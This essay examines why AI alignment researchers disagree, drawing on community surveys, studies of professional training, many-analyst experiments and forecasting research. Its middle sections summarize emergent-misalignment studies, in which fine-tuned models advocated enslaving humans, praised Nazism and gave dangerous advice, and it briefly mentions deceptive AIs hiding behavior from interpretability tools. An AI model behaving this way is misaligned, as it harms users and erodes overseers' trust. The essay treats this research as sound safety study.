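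Even among the attendees, estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%. Some commenters thought the organizers had drawn heavily on one intellectual circle. One of them listed other groups worried about existential risk, including people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, academic machine-learning researchers and supporters of a pause in AI development.

### How well alignment researchers know one another

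If researchers keep their assumptions to themselves, their colleagues should sometimes misjudge what they think. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, tested this by surveying about 125 alignment researchers on their own views and their guesses about the community's views. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the researchers were very good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favored. They knew that evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) were popular and that theoretical work was not.

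Respondents were worse at predicting some of the community's broader beliefs. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought that other alignment researchers did. They also wrongly guessed that the community saw alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, and underestimated how optimistic it was about making progress on alignment before AGI arrives. This may be because people can see what their colleagues work on but have to guess what they expect. The colleagues who talk most about short timelines may also give a misleading impression of what the rest believe.

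Another explanation is that people guessed the views of alignment researchers in general correctly, but seemed wrong because the survey's respondents weren't representative. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

AE Studio also found that scores on personality and moral-values questionnaires could predict researchers' positions on alignment better than chance. Of these scores, how much a researcher valued liberty was the best predictor of support for pausing or slowing AI development. Differences in researchers' views could therefore come from temperament rather than training. But AE Studio didn't report whether temperament predicted these positions better than research background did, and people with different temperaments may choose different fields.

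Longer interviews show differences among people who share a label such as "safety researcher". *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Seven largely accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The experts also understood the questions differently, and some replaced the interviewer's definition of human-level AI with one they preferred.

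The same problem appeared in polls run by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) reported in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* that people they talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. In the next round, *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then asked forum readers to vote on them. Of the readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. The panel was split, and some members said it would depend on details such as how much pressure training put on the model.

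We can't take this as a difference between experts and amateurs. One commenter counted about half of the panel as working mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme future suffering. The forum readers had chosen to vote, and some may also have been alignment researchers.

The comments are more informative than the votes. One statement was that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models playing the role of a misaligned AI. CaML defined role-playing in a footnote, but one reader still called the question meaningless, arguing that role-playing is all a language model does. Another statement was that animal suffering would not persist after AGI. Some readers took this to mean that all suffering would end, but the organizers meant nearly all. One voter changed an answer considerably after reading the organizers' explanation. These people were responding to short statements on a forum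 they shared, so people don't need to come from different professions to interpret the same words differently.

### Who writes with whom

Researchers may learn each other's unstated assumptions by working together, as the laser builders learned about their equipment through personal contact. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers together, using 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their study, safety means work on problems such as robustness and deceptive AI, while ethics covers fairness, accountability and present social harms. They classified each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers.

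Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups.

However, the headline figure of 83.1% seems to leave out about half of the authors. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. So for every 100 collaborations between the groups, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which means 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within a group. This calculation works only if we ignore collaborations with authors who had written on both subjects, and those authors made up 51% of the network. Researchers who work on only one subject rarely write with those who work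 only on the other, but many work on both.

Co-authorship is also weak evidence of why the groups are separate. Someone who studies bias in lending and someone who studies deceptive models need different collaborators, even if they had the same training in machine learning and have the same expectations about generalization. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers, so they missed the forum posts where rationalist writers and many agent-foundations researchers publish their work.

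## Controlled studies of what professional training does to judgment

Field's survey can't show whether safety researchers and academics already disagreed before they chose their careers. Suppose researchers ask theorists and experimentalists how likely a model's good behavior is to survive a large gain in capability, and the average answers are 30% and 60%. Two very different histories could produce that result:

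| | Theorists before training | Experimentalists before training | Theorists after training | Experimentalists after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People chose a field that suited their views | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Training changed their views | 45% | 45% | 30% | 60% |

The survey supplies only the last two columns. Nobody seems to have collected the first two for alignment researchers, but psychologists have collected similar data on other professions.

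### Two years of graduate school

In the early 20th century the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that practice at one task, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, did little for performance on slightly different ones. Many psychologists concluded that studying a subject doesn't improve people's reasoning outside it. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett challenged this view in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988). They tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan on four kinds of question:

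- **Statistical reasoning.** Two weeks into a baseball season, the leading batter typically has an average of about .450, yet nobody has ever finished a season that high. Why? The best answer is that a high average after a few games may be luck.
- **Methodological reasoning.** A mayor gives a police chief credit for a 12% fall in crime. The most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.
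- **Conditional reasoning.** An airport official has to check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera shot. Each passenger's form shows "entering" or "transit" on one side and a list of inoculations on the other. The official needs to turn over the forms marked "entering" and those whose list doesn't include cholera.
- **Verbal reasoning.** These questions resembled those in graduate admissions tests. Lehman and colleagues expected students in all four fields to improve slightly on them, which would give a baseline for comparison.

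They began by comparing first-year students with third-year students. This comparison is quick, but it can show learning where there was none. Imagine 100 students who average 50 and learn nothing in two years. If the weakest 25, who average 30, drop out, the 75 who reach third year will average about 57 and seem to have improved by seven points. Something like this could have happened in chemistry at Michigan, where 46% of students dropped out and those who left had lower admissions scores.

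Lehman and colleagues therefore retested the first-year students two years later (77 in law, 87 in medicine, 24 in psychology and 18 in chemistry). These students had started with similar scores across the four fields, except in verbal reasoning, where the law students were slightly ahead. There was therefore little sign that people who already reasoned well about statistics were more likely to choose psychology.

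Taking a test twice can also raise scores, so each student got a different version the second time. As a further check, 129 other medical students took both versions about six weeks apart, and their reasoning scores didn't rise. The same was true of about 80 law students.

| Field | Statistical and methodological reasoning | Conditional reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Large improvement | Improvement |
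| Medicine | Substantial improvement | Improvement |
| Law | No clear improvement | Improvement |
| Chemistry | No improvement | No improvement |

The fields differed on statistical and methodological questions by more than chance would easily explain. Chance could more easily explain the differences in conditional reasoning, so there is weaker evidence that law students learn more of it than chemistry students do. Verbal scores rose slightly and by similar amounts in all four fields, which makes it less likely that the psychology students were developing faster in general.

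The results fit what the students were studying. Medical teachers told students how often tests give false results and asked them whether a particular test was worth paying for. They also pointed out that smokers are likely to have other habits, such as drinking coffee. Law students got a lot of practice with permissions and obligations. In their first two years, chemistry students rarely met problems with many uncertain causes.

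Lehman and colleagues then compared first- and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Psychology students there seemed to gain less, so the researchers separated those in areas such as social and clinical psychology from those in areas such as physiology and learning. In the first group, third-year students got 64% of the statistical and methodological questions right, compared with 41% for first-year students. In the second group, third-year students did slightly worse than first-year students. This difference between the groups may be a fluke, because the researchers chose the split after seeing the smaller gain and the second group had only eight first-year and nine third-year students. If it is real, people with the same degree can learn different habits from their daily work.

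Retesting the same people controls for differences in their initial scores, but not for differences in how readily they learn. People who choose psychology may be more willing to learn statistics than people who choose chemistry. Only random assignment would rule this out, and universities don't assign graduate students to departments at random.

These questions are also very different from questions about future AI. Experts agree on why batting averages fall, and students who get such things wrong in their courses can find out. Researchers who rarely get feedback could pick up a bad habit as easily as a good one. The study makes it plausible that two years of training changes what people notice, such as a small sample or a missing comparison group, even outside their own subject. But it doesn't show that training changes what they believe about an open question.

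### The curse of knowledge

Yudkowsky's claim that speakers underestimate inferential distance resembles the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something can't fully ignore it when they guess what others think.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people would still make this error if it cost them money. They asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports written that January. They then showed other students the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and paid them for guessing the first group's average prediction to within 10%. The best strategy was to ignore the actual earnings. Camerer and colleagues measured how far people failed to do so with a number, w:

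guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's average prediction

Someone who ignores the actual earnings has a w of 0, and someone who assumes everybody knew them has a w of 1. For example, if the first group predicted $3.00 and the company earned $4.00, guessing that the group predicted $3.40 means a w of 0.4. The informed students' guesses were generally too close to the actual earnings. Students who guessed the first group's predictions without knowing the earnings didn't show this bias.

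One of the reports, on the company Diamond Shamrock, suggests how the error might arise. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably matter less in 1980. If you already know the 1980 figure, this remark seems to make the increase predictable, but otherwise it is one detail among many. A researcher who has accepted an argument about AI may similarly think its crucial step is obvious.

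Camerer and colleagues told 13 students the right answer after each guess, but these students did no better overall than 19 who weren't told. The groups were small and there were only eight companies, so people might still learn with more practice. Trading helped more than feedback. After two groups of nine informed students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, their guesses showed about half as much bias. The less biased students traded slightly more than their share, which may have helped the others correct themselves.

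Elizabeth Newton's tapping study, from her 1990 psychology doctorate at Stanford, is better known. *Tappers and Listeners*, a short retelling from The Pastor's Workshop, describes how some people chose from a list of 25 famous songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped the rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name the song. Tappers, who could imagine the melody as they tapped, expected listeners to succeed about half the time. Listeners heard only knocking and named three of 120 songs (2.5%).

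Tapping is an unusually bad way to communicate. Someone explaining an argument can answer questions and try different words, so we can't use Newton's figures to estimate how often researchers misjudge each other. The basic finding should still apply to alignment, because it concerns what a listener understands today, even if the AI under discussion is far off. Speakers can check this understanding immediately by asking the listener to repeat the argument, as Soares did with Ngo.

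Neither experiment compared people from different fields. A specialist can overestimate what a colleague in the same field knows, so the curse of knowledge, rather than a difference in research tradition, could be why many explanations fail. But it can't explain why Ngo still disagreed with Yudkowsky after summarizing his argument well.

### Many teams, one dataset

If researchers' backgrounds strongly affect their conclusions, those backgrounds should partly predict what they conclude from the same evidence. Many-analyst studies, in which many teams use the same data to answer the same question, can test this.

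In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The team leaders came from fields including psychology, statistics, economics, sociology and linguistics. Their data covered 2,053 players and every referee those players had met in their professional careers. The teams' median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned.

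The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine didn't. The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because 24 of the 29 estimates were between 1.0 and 1.5, and the highest had a margin of error from 0.11 to 79. But a reader who saw only one team's paper could easily have misjudged how certain the answer was.

The teams' results differed partly because they adjusted for 21 different combinations of factors, such as a player's position, height or league. Expertise explained little of the spread, since results from the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials varied about as much as the others. Analyses that other participants rated highly didn't produce noticeably different results either.

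Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data had a correlation of only 0.14 with their results. With 29 teams, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49, so the study can't rule out a substantial influence. Their beliefs at the end of the project had a correlation of 0.41 with their results, which suggests that they changed their minds in response to what they found.

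In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using surveys from 31 countries. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. Slightly more than half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12.

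*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a brain-imaging project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one dataset, and no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

Breznau and colleagues measured each researcher's expertise, attitude toward immigration and prior belief in the hypothesis. These characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the numerical results. This figure may understate the importance of background, because much of the variation was among models from the same team, which share the same background. But everything Breznau and colleagues measured, including the teams' choices of method, still left 82% of the variation between teams unexplained.

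Some of the spread may have come from teams answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, notes that the data included several measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration might affect support for housing and pensions differently, so two teams could both be right. Breznau and Rinke replied in *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis. Both points seem right. People who argue about whether AI is "aligned" are often in the same situation, because several narrower questions could stand for their broad one.

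The economist George Borjas and Breznau later reanalyzed the experiment and did find a role for ideology. Teams that favored immigration tended to report more positive effects of immigration on support for social policies, and teams that opposed it tended to report more negative ones. The teams' choices of statistical model largely accounted for the difference. Other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

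The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. If two equally large groups differ by about 0.22 standard deviations on average, group membership explains just 1.2% of the variation. That difference could matter to someone trying to learn the truth about immigration, but it would hardly help predict a particular team's result. Ideology also differs from training, since people may have formed their views on immigration long before they became social scientists.

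### Habits and conclusions

Graduate training changed how Michigan students reasoned, yet researchers' measured backgrounds did little to predict what they concluded from the same data. Both can be true if a conclusion depends on many separate choices. Suppose a team's result depends on 20 independent choices that matter equally, and its members' training completely determines one of them. Training would then predict that choice perfectly but explain only 5% of the variation in results. Lehman and colleagues' test questions were closer to measuring single choices, while a many-analyst study measures the combined result of all of them.

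Lehman and colleagues compared kinds of training, whereas the many-analyst studies mostly compared amounts, for instance by asking whether someone had taught statistics. Of Breznau and colleagues' participants, 46% had a background in sociology and 25% in political science, and people in both fields learn similar ways to analyze surveys. Someone who trains neural networks and someone who proves theorems about ideal agents probably have less in common. The many-analyst results are a reason not to assume that background explains disagreement, but they don't show that it has little effect in alignment.

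Prior beliefs may also matter more when evidence is weaker. Suppose two people give a hypothesis probabilities of 20% and 80%, and they agree about how to read new evidence. If the evidence is 100 times as likely when the hypothesis is true, they will move to about 96% and 99.8%. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, they will move to about 27% and 86%, and the gap will hardly shrink. The soccer analysts had a large dataset, while people forecasting superintelligence have much weaker evidence, so we can infer little about the forecasters from a small influence of prior beliefs on the analysts.

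The soccer analysts could also investigate their disagreements. One team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The data listed only each player's current club and league, but many of the red cards came from earlier in the players' careers. The organizers asked the ten teams that had made these adjustments to rerun their models without the adjustments, then let each team choose which version to keep. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that darker-skinned players got more red cards for unknown reasons. Alignment researchers can investigate their disagreements in the same way when they experiment on existing models, but they can't rerun an analysis of a system that nobody has built.

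### A study of alignment trainees

A training program for new alignment researchers could test selection and training separately. Its organizers would recruit people willing to do either mathematical or experimental work and assign them to one by lottery. Before the program began, they would also question applicants who insisted on one kind of work. If those who insisted on mathematical work already differed from those who insisted on experimental work, that would be evidence of selection. If the randomly assigned groups started out alike and later differed, training would be the likely cause.

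Everyone, including those who dropped out, would answer questions when they applied, when they finished and a year later. One question would be how likely a particular model's good behavior is to last, given its training and test results. Another would be how probable those results are if the good behavior is robust, and how probable they are if it is fragile, which is where Ana and Carla differed. A few others should concern something that neither kind of work is likely to affect, like the verbal questions at Michigan.

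The study wouldn't have to be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

16 × (1 − r²) / d²

To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the organizers would need about 64 people in each group if they asked questions only after training. If they also asked before training, and the correlation between people's earlier and later answers was 0.7, they would need about 33 in each group. A single program might be too small even for that, but several could combine their results.

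The organizers could test communication in the same study. Before and after the program, they would ask trainees to explain an argument to a partner and predict how many questions about it the partner would answer correctly. Half the pairs would come from the same kind of work and half from different kinds. If the mixed pairs did worse only after training, training would probably have made communication harder. If the two groups' expectations diverged but the mixed pairs understood each other just as well, tacit priors would be a poor explanation for why researchers misunderstand each other. A program of a few months might change people much less than a doctorate, so finding no effect would not rule out an effect from a whole career.

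## Forecasting tests of intuitions about generalization

Researchers can quickly test one another's expectations by predicting the results of experiments that take only a few days. People who can't explain what they expect from a training method can still say how likely they think a particular result is, and their answers reveal something about their tacit priors. They have to answer before they see the result, because afterwards it is easy to believe they expected it all along.

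The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues first reported it in February 2025.

### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. But its answers also included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

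The researchers then changed the training data to find the cause. The model didn't become broadly misaligned when they trained it on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. Training it to comply with harmful requests didn't have the same effect either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responded to the intent behind the examples as well as their content. The misalignment was stronger in the more capable GPT-4.1, at about 50%, and nearly absent in weaker models.

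In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans offered a partial explanation. Human writing contains many generally malicious characters, but hardly any who are kind and honest in everything except Python code. A malicious character may therefore be the simpler way to fit the training data. But Evans pointed out that neural networks can also learn very specific behaviors. Before the experiment, someone could have argued from simplicity that the model would only learn to write insecure code, since that is also a short rule.

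### What experts expected

Before publishing, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans said the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the respondents as AI safety researchers.

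Mixing in other results was a good idea because the respondents didn't know which ones were real, so the curse of knowledge couldn't distort their answers. But Evans, who called it "a little survey" in the interview, doesn't say in his accounts how many people took part, how they rated each result or what their backgrounds were. Without those details, the survey can't show whether, for example, mathematicians were more surprised than experimentalists. Ratings of surprise are also hard to score, because someone who calls a result "highly surprising" might have given it a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

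The survey suggests that many safety researchers expected narrow training to have mostly narrow effects. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted the result. That expectation may have been a widely shared, unstated assumption, in which case it would not explain disagreements among the researchers who held it.

### People who said they weren't surprised

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the result in *On Emergent Misalignment*, and thought most people who claimed to have expected it were misremembering. One reader found the result straightforward, since the researchers had deliberately trained the model to work against its users. When Evans told him about the survey, he said he disagreed with the researchers who took it. Another reader, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had expected that changing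 some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably. Mowshowitz agreed this was correct but gave the prediction little credit. A third reader had wrongly expected the model to become less capable in general and to start volunteering to hack things when asked to analyze code, a guess specific enough to check.

Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought it meant that a model's ideas of good code and good behavior had become tangled together, which might keep AIs useful for longer before they became dangerous, though it didn't change his view of how things would eventually end. One of *Nature*'s referees concluded that alignment was more fragile than people had believed. The two readings are compatible, but they show that people surprised by the same experiment can have opposite feelings about it.

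The referees for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* disagreed about how surprising its result was. According to the peer-review file, one found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another called the observation novel in a first report, then wrote in a second that it "isn't surprising". This referee cited earlier work showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses requests. That work doesn't seem to explain the result, because the models that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing did not become broadly malicious. The first referee wrote about instrumental and terminal goals, and the second about unlearning and complex systems, so they may have come from different fields. But both were anonymous, and they judged how surprising the result was after seeing it.

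In a later forum discussion, one writer said they would have predicted something like emergent misalignment five years earlier. They had always expected training to generalize in many strange ways, and were confident only that developers wouldn't get what they wanted. Someone replied that the details were informative, because the model resembled a cartoon villain from human fiction and not an inscrutable alien. The writer thought this was the wrong lesson. They took the main lesson to be that people have very little ability to predict how a model will generalize.

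### Scoring a vague prediction

Suppose Dana and Eli make forecasts before the experiment. Dana is 95% sure that something strange will happen and divides that probability equally among 19 kinds of strange result, including the model starting to act like a villain. Eli thinks there is only a 20% chance of anything strange, but expects the model to act like a villain if something strange does happen.

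| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of something strange | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of a villain | 5% | 20% |

Dana gave nearly five times as much probability as Eli to the right answer on whether something strange happened, but Eli gave four times as much as Dana to the right answer on what happened. The first question matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a training method at all, and the second to someone deciding which examples to remove from a dataset.

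"I expected something strange" is hard to score because the speaker usually hasn't given a probability or said what would count as strange. The same person could have claimed success if the model had become timid or started answering every question in code, so the prediction needs to rule some outcomes out. The forum writer's claim that nobody can predict how models will generalize is easier to test because it implies that forecasters will do badly over many experiments.

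### How large is the effect?

Even a forecast of "broad misalignment" is too vague without a way of measuring it. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. The 20% figure comes from eight questions they selected after seeing some results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was about 6%. One referee pointed out that this figure was around 3% or less for models other than GPT-4o. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the same questions, and that their aim was to show that the effect exists. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) argues that the standard evaluation overestimates the effect.

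*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* (2025) offers another interpretation, in which the training damages the filter that safety training had put on the model. In one test, GPT-4o judged the retrained model's answers far more likely to come from a human than its own. But Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers after using insecure code to train a model that had never had safety training, and so had no such filter to damage. Training the same model on secure code didn't produce misaligned answers at a similar rate. However, the model answered everything with code, so they put their questions inside a small web program. A referee objected that this format was too similar to the training data.

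*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reported a stronger effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with 6% for the best earlier open model, and the effect appeared even in very small models. A commenter objected that the new training data made the task easier, because going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a much smaller step than going from code to relationship advice. The commenter thought the results showed how hard the larger step was. The team replied that this was a matter of definition, and that they saw going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that someone murder their husband as a big step. The two sides accepted the same percentages but disagreed about what "broad" means, so this was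 at least partly a representational mismatch.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models. They also trained each model on secure code, and counted the effect only if the insecure-code version behaved significantly worse than the secure-code version. Two models, both very large, showed the effect in each of two runs, and three more showed it in only one run.

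They also tested copies of the models saved during training. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they found an earlier copy that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and wasn't significantly misaligned. In the other two, the best copies without significant misalignment had learned 75% and 87% of the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be a simple fix, based on their own training curves for a different model. A machine-learning researcher who expected early stopping to work because it is the field's standard remedy would have been mostly right about these models.

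But the remedy differs slightly from the usual one, because Schreiber and Goldstein also had to test each copy for misalignment. Results on held-out coding tasks would not have reliably shown when to stop. Someone who didn't expect the problem would have had no reason to test for it.

### Optimists, pessimists and people who know which cases go wrong

One experiment says little about anyone's judgment. Over many experiments, we can use the Brier score, where lower is better:

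Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the effect appears and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose it appears in 22% of experiments. An optimist who always gives it a 10% chance scores 0.22 × 0.9² + 0.78 × 0.1² = 0.186. A pessimist who always says 40% scores 0.204. Someone who always says 22% scores 0.172, which is the best anyone can do by giving the same answer every time.

To do better, a forecaster has to know something about which cases go wrong. A forecaster might divide the experiments into a riskier half and a safer half, and predict 38% for the first and 6% for the second. If those are the true rates, the score falls to 0.146. But if the same forecaster is too pessimistic and adds 18 percentage points to every answer, the score rises to 0.178, slightly worse than that of someone who knows only the overall rate.

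A second measure, AUROC, is not affected by this kind of general pessimism. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen experiment in which the effect appeared than to a randomly chosen one in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0.186 | 0.50 |
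| Always says 22% | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| Always says 40% | 0.204 | 0.50 |
| Says 38% or 6% | 0.146 | 0.73 |
| Says 56% or 24% | 0.178 | 0.73 |

Much of the argument about alignment is between people who are generally optimistic and people who are generally pessimistic. In forecasting tests like these, neither attitude helps someone tell dangerous training data from harmless data.

### The Alignment Forecasting benchmark

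The 22% comes from experiments in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues created over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets will make one kind of bad behavior significantly more likely. The increase must also be larger than the changes that harmless training causes in that model. To find the answers, they trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each kind of behavior.

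They then tested AI systems as forecasters on the five most capable models, using datasets whose results the forecasters hadn't seen. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict the effects of their own training scored 0.45.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the question into four factors:

- how often this kind of bad behavior appeared in earlier training runs
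- how consistently the dataset encourages this behavior, according to an AI that has examined it
- how strongly the dataset encourages whichever bad behavior it encourages most
- how often the model chose the bad answers before training

A simple statistical formula, with weights learned from the earlier runs, turned these factors into a probability. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134.

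When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them itself, its AUROC was 0.785, nearly as good as the formula's. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%. So the four factors were enough for the model to rank the cases well, but it needed feedback from past results to turn the ranking into good probabilities. The same may be true of people, in which case researchers who write down the reasons for their intuitions should also check how much weight each reason deserves.

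The formula relied almost entirely on the third factor. Chen and colleagues included it because research on emergent misalignment had suggested that bad data can give a model a generally bad character. That result surprised many of the researchers who were surveyed before it came out, so they probably would not have listed such a factor. Experiments can show people factors they would not think to mention when asked for their assumptions, since people can only state what they already believe in some form.

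These results count against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can predict how training will generalize. But Chen and colleagues asked only about kinds of bad behavior that had already been named, and the forum writer worried mostly about kinds nobody had thought of. The researchers also studied only fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples, and their multiple-choice questions may not reflect how models behave in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove bad examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

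### Comparing forecasters by background

Chen and colleagues tested AI forecasters, so we don't know how well people would do or whether their backgrounds would matter. A similar test with human forecasters could measure both. Its organizers might recruit 30 people from each of the four research traditions and describe 100 fine-tuning experiments that nobody has run yet. Everyone would see the same information about each model, its training data and how it will be evaluated, then give a probability that the bad behavior will increase. The organizers would pay people according to their Brier scores. They should record each person's degree, current work and reading separately, because Gates's interviews gave conflicting results under two ways of labeling people's fields.

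Average forecasts would show whether researchers from some traditions are more pessimistic than others, and AUROCs would show whether some are better at picking out the dangerous cases. The organizers should also check whether people from the same tradition worry about the same experiments. Two groups could have the same average forecast and the same AUROC even though one worries about datasets with factual errors and the other about datasets with malicious advice. That difference would be good evidence that the groups expect models to generalize differently, and a survey asking how worried people are wouldn't detect it.

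After making their forecasts, people could rate Chen and colleagues' four factors for some of the experiments. If machine-learning researchers think insecure code will affect only coding, while rationalist writers think it encourages bad behavior in general, their ratings on the third factor should differ. If the ratings match and the forecasts still differ, the groups may be giving the factors different weights, or using a factor that isn't on the list.

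With 100 experiments, of which about 22 show the effect, one person's AUROC would have a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the test would be better at comparing groups than at identifying the best individual forecasters. Machine-learning researchers might also do well because they have run similar experiments. To allow for this, the organizers could include some unfamiliar training methods and reveal the results of the first 50 experiments before people forecast the rest. If the groups' forecasts quickly became more similar, feedback would probably be enough to correct the assumptions about fine-tuning that people had picked up from their research backgrounds.

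## Structured attempts to make tacit priors explicit

Forecasts of experiments can show that two researchers expect different results from a training method, but rarely why. Several groups have looked for the reasons directly, by having opponents question each other for weeks, diagramming arguments, or asking experts carefully designed questions about probability. In one long project on AI risk, participants learned each other's arguments quite well but hardly changed their minds.

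### The 2022 tournament

That project grew out of the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' near-term forecasts were closer. Experts thought an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters said 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, before either group expected.

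Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Different priors could produce the same pattern, since there is much less evidence about 2100 than about next year. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

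Some readers blamed inferential distance. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them. The institute designed its next study partly to test this explanation.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

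In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran in April and May 2023. They later published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

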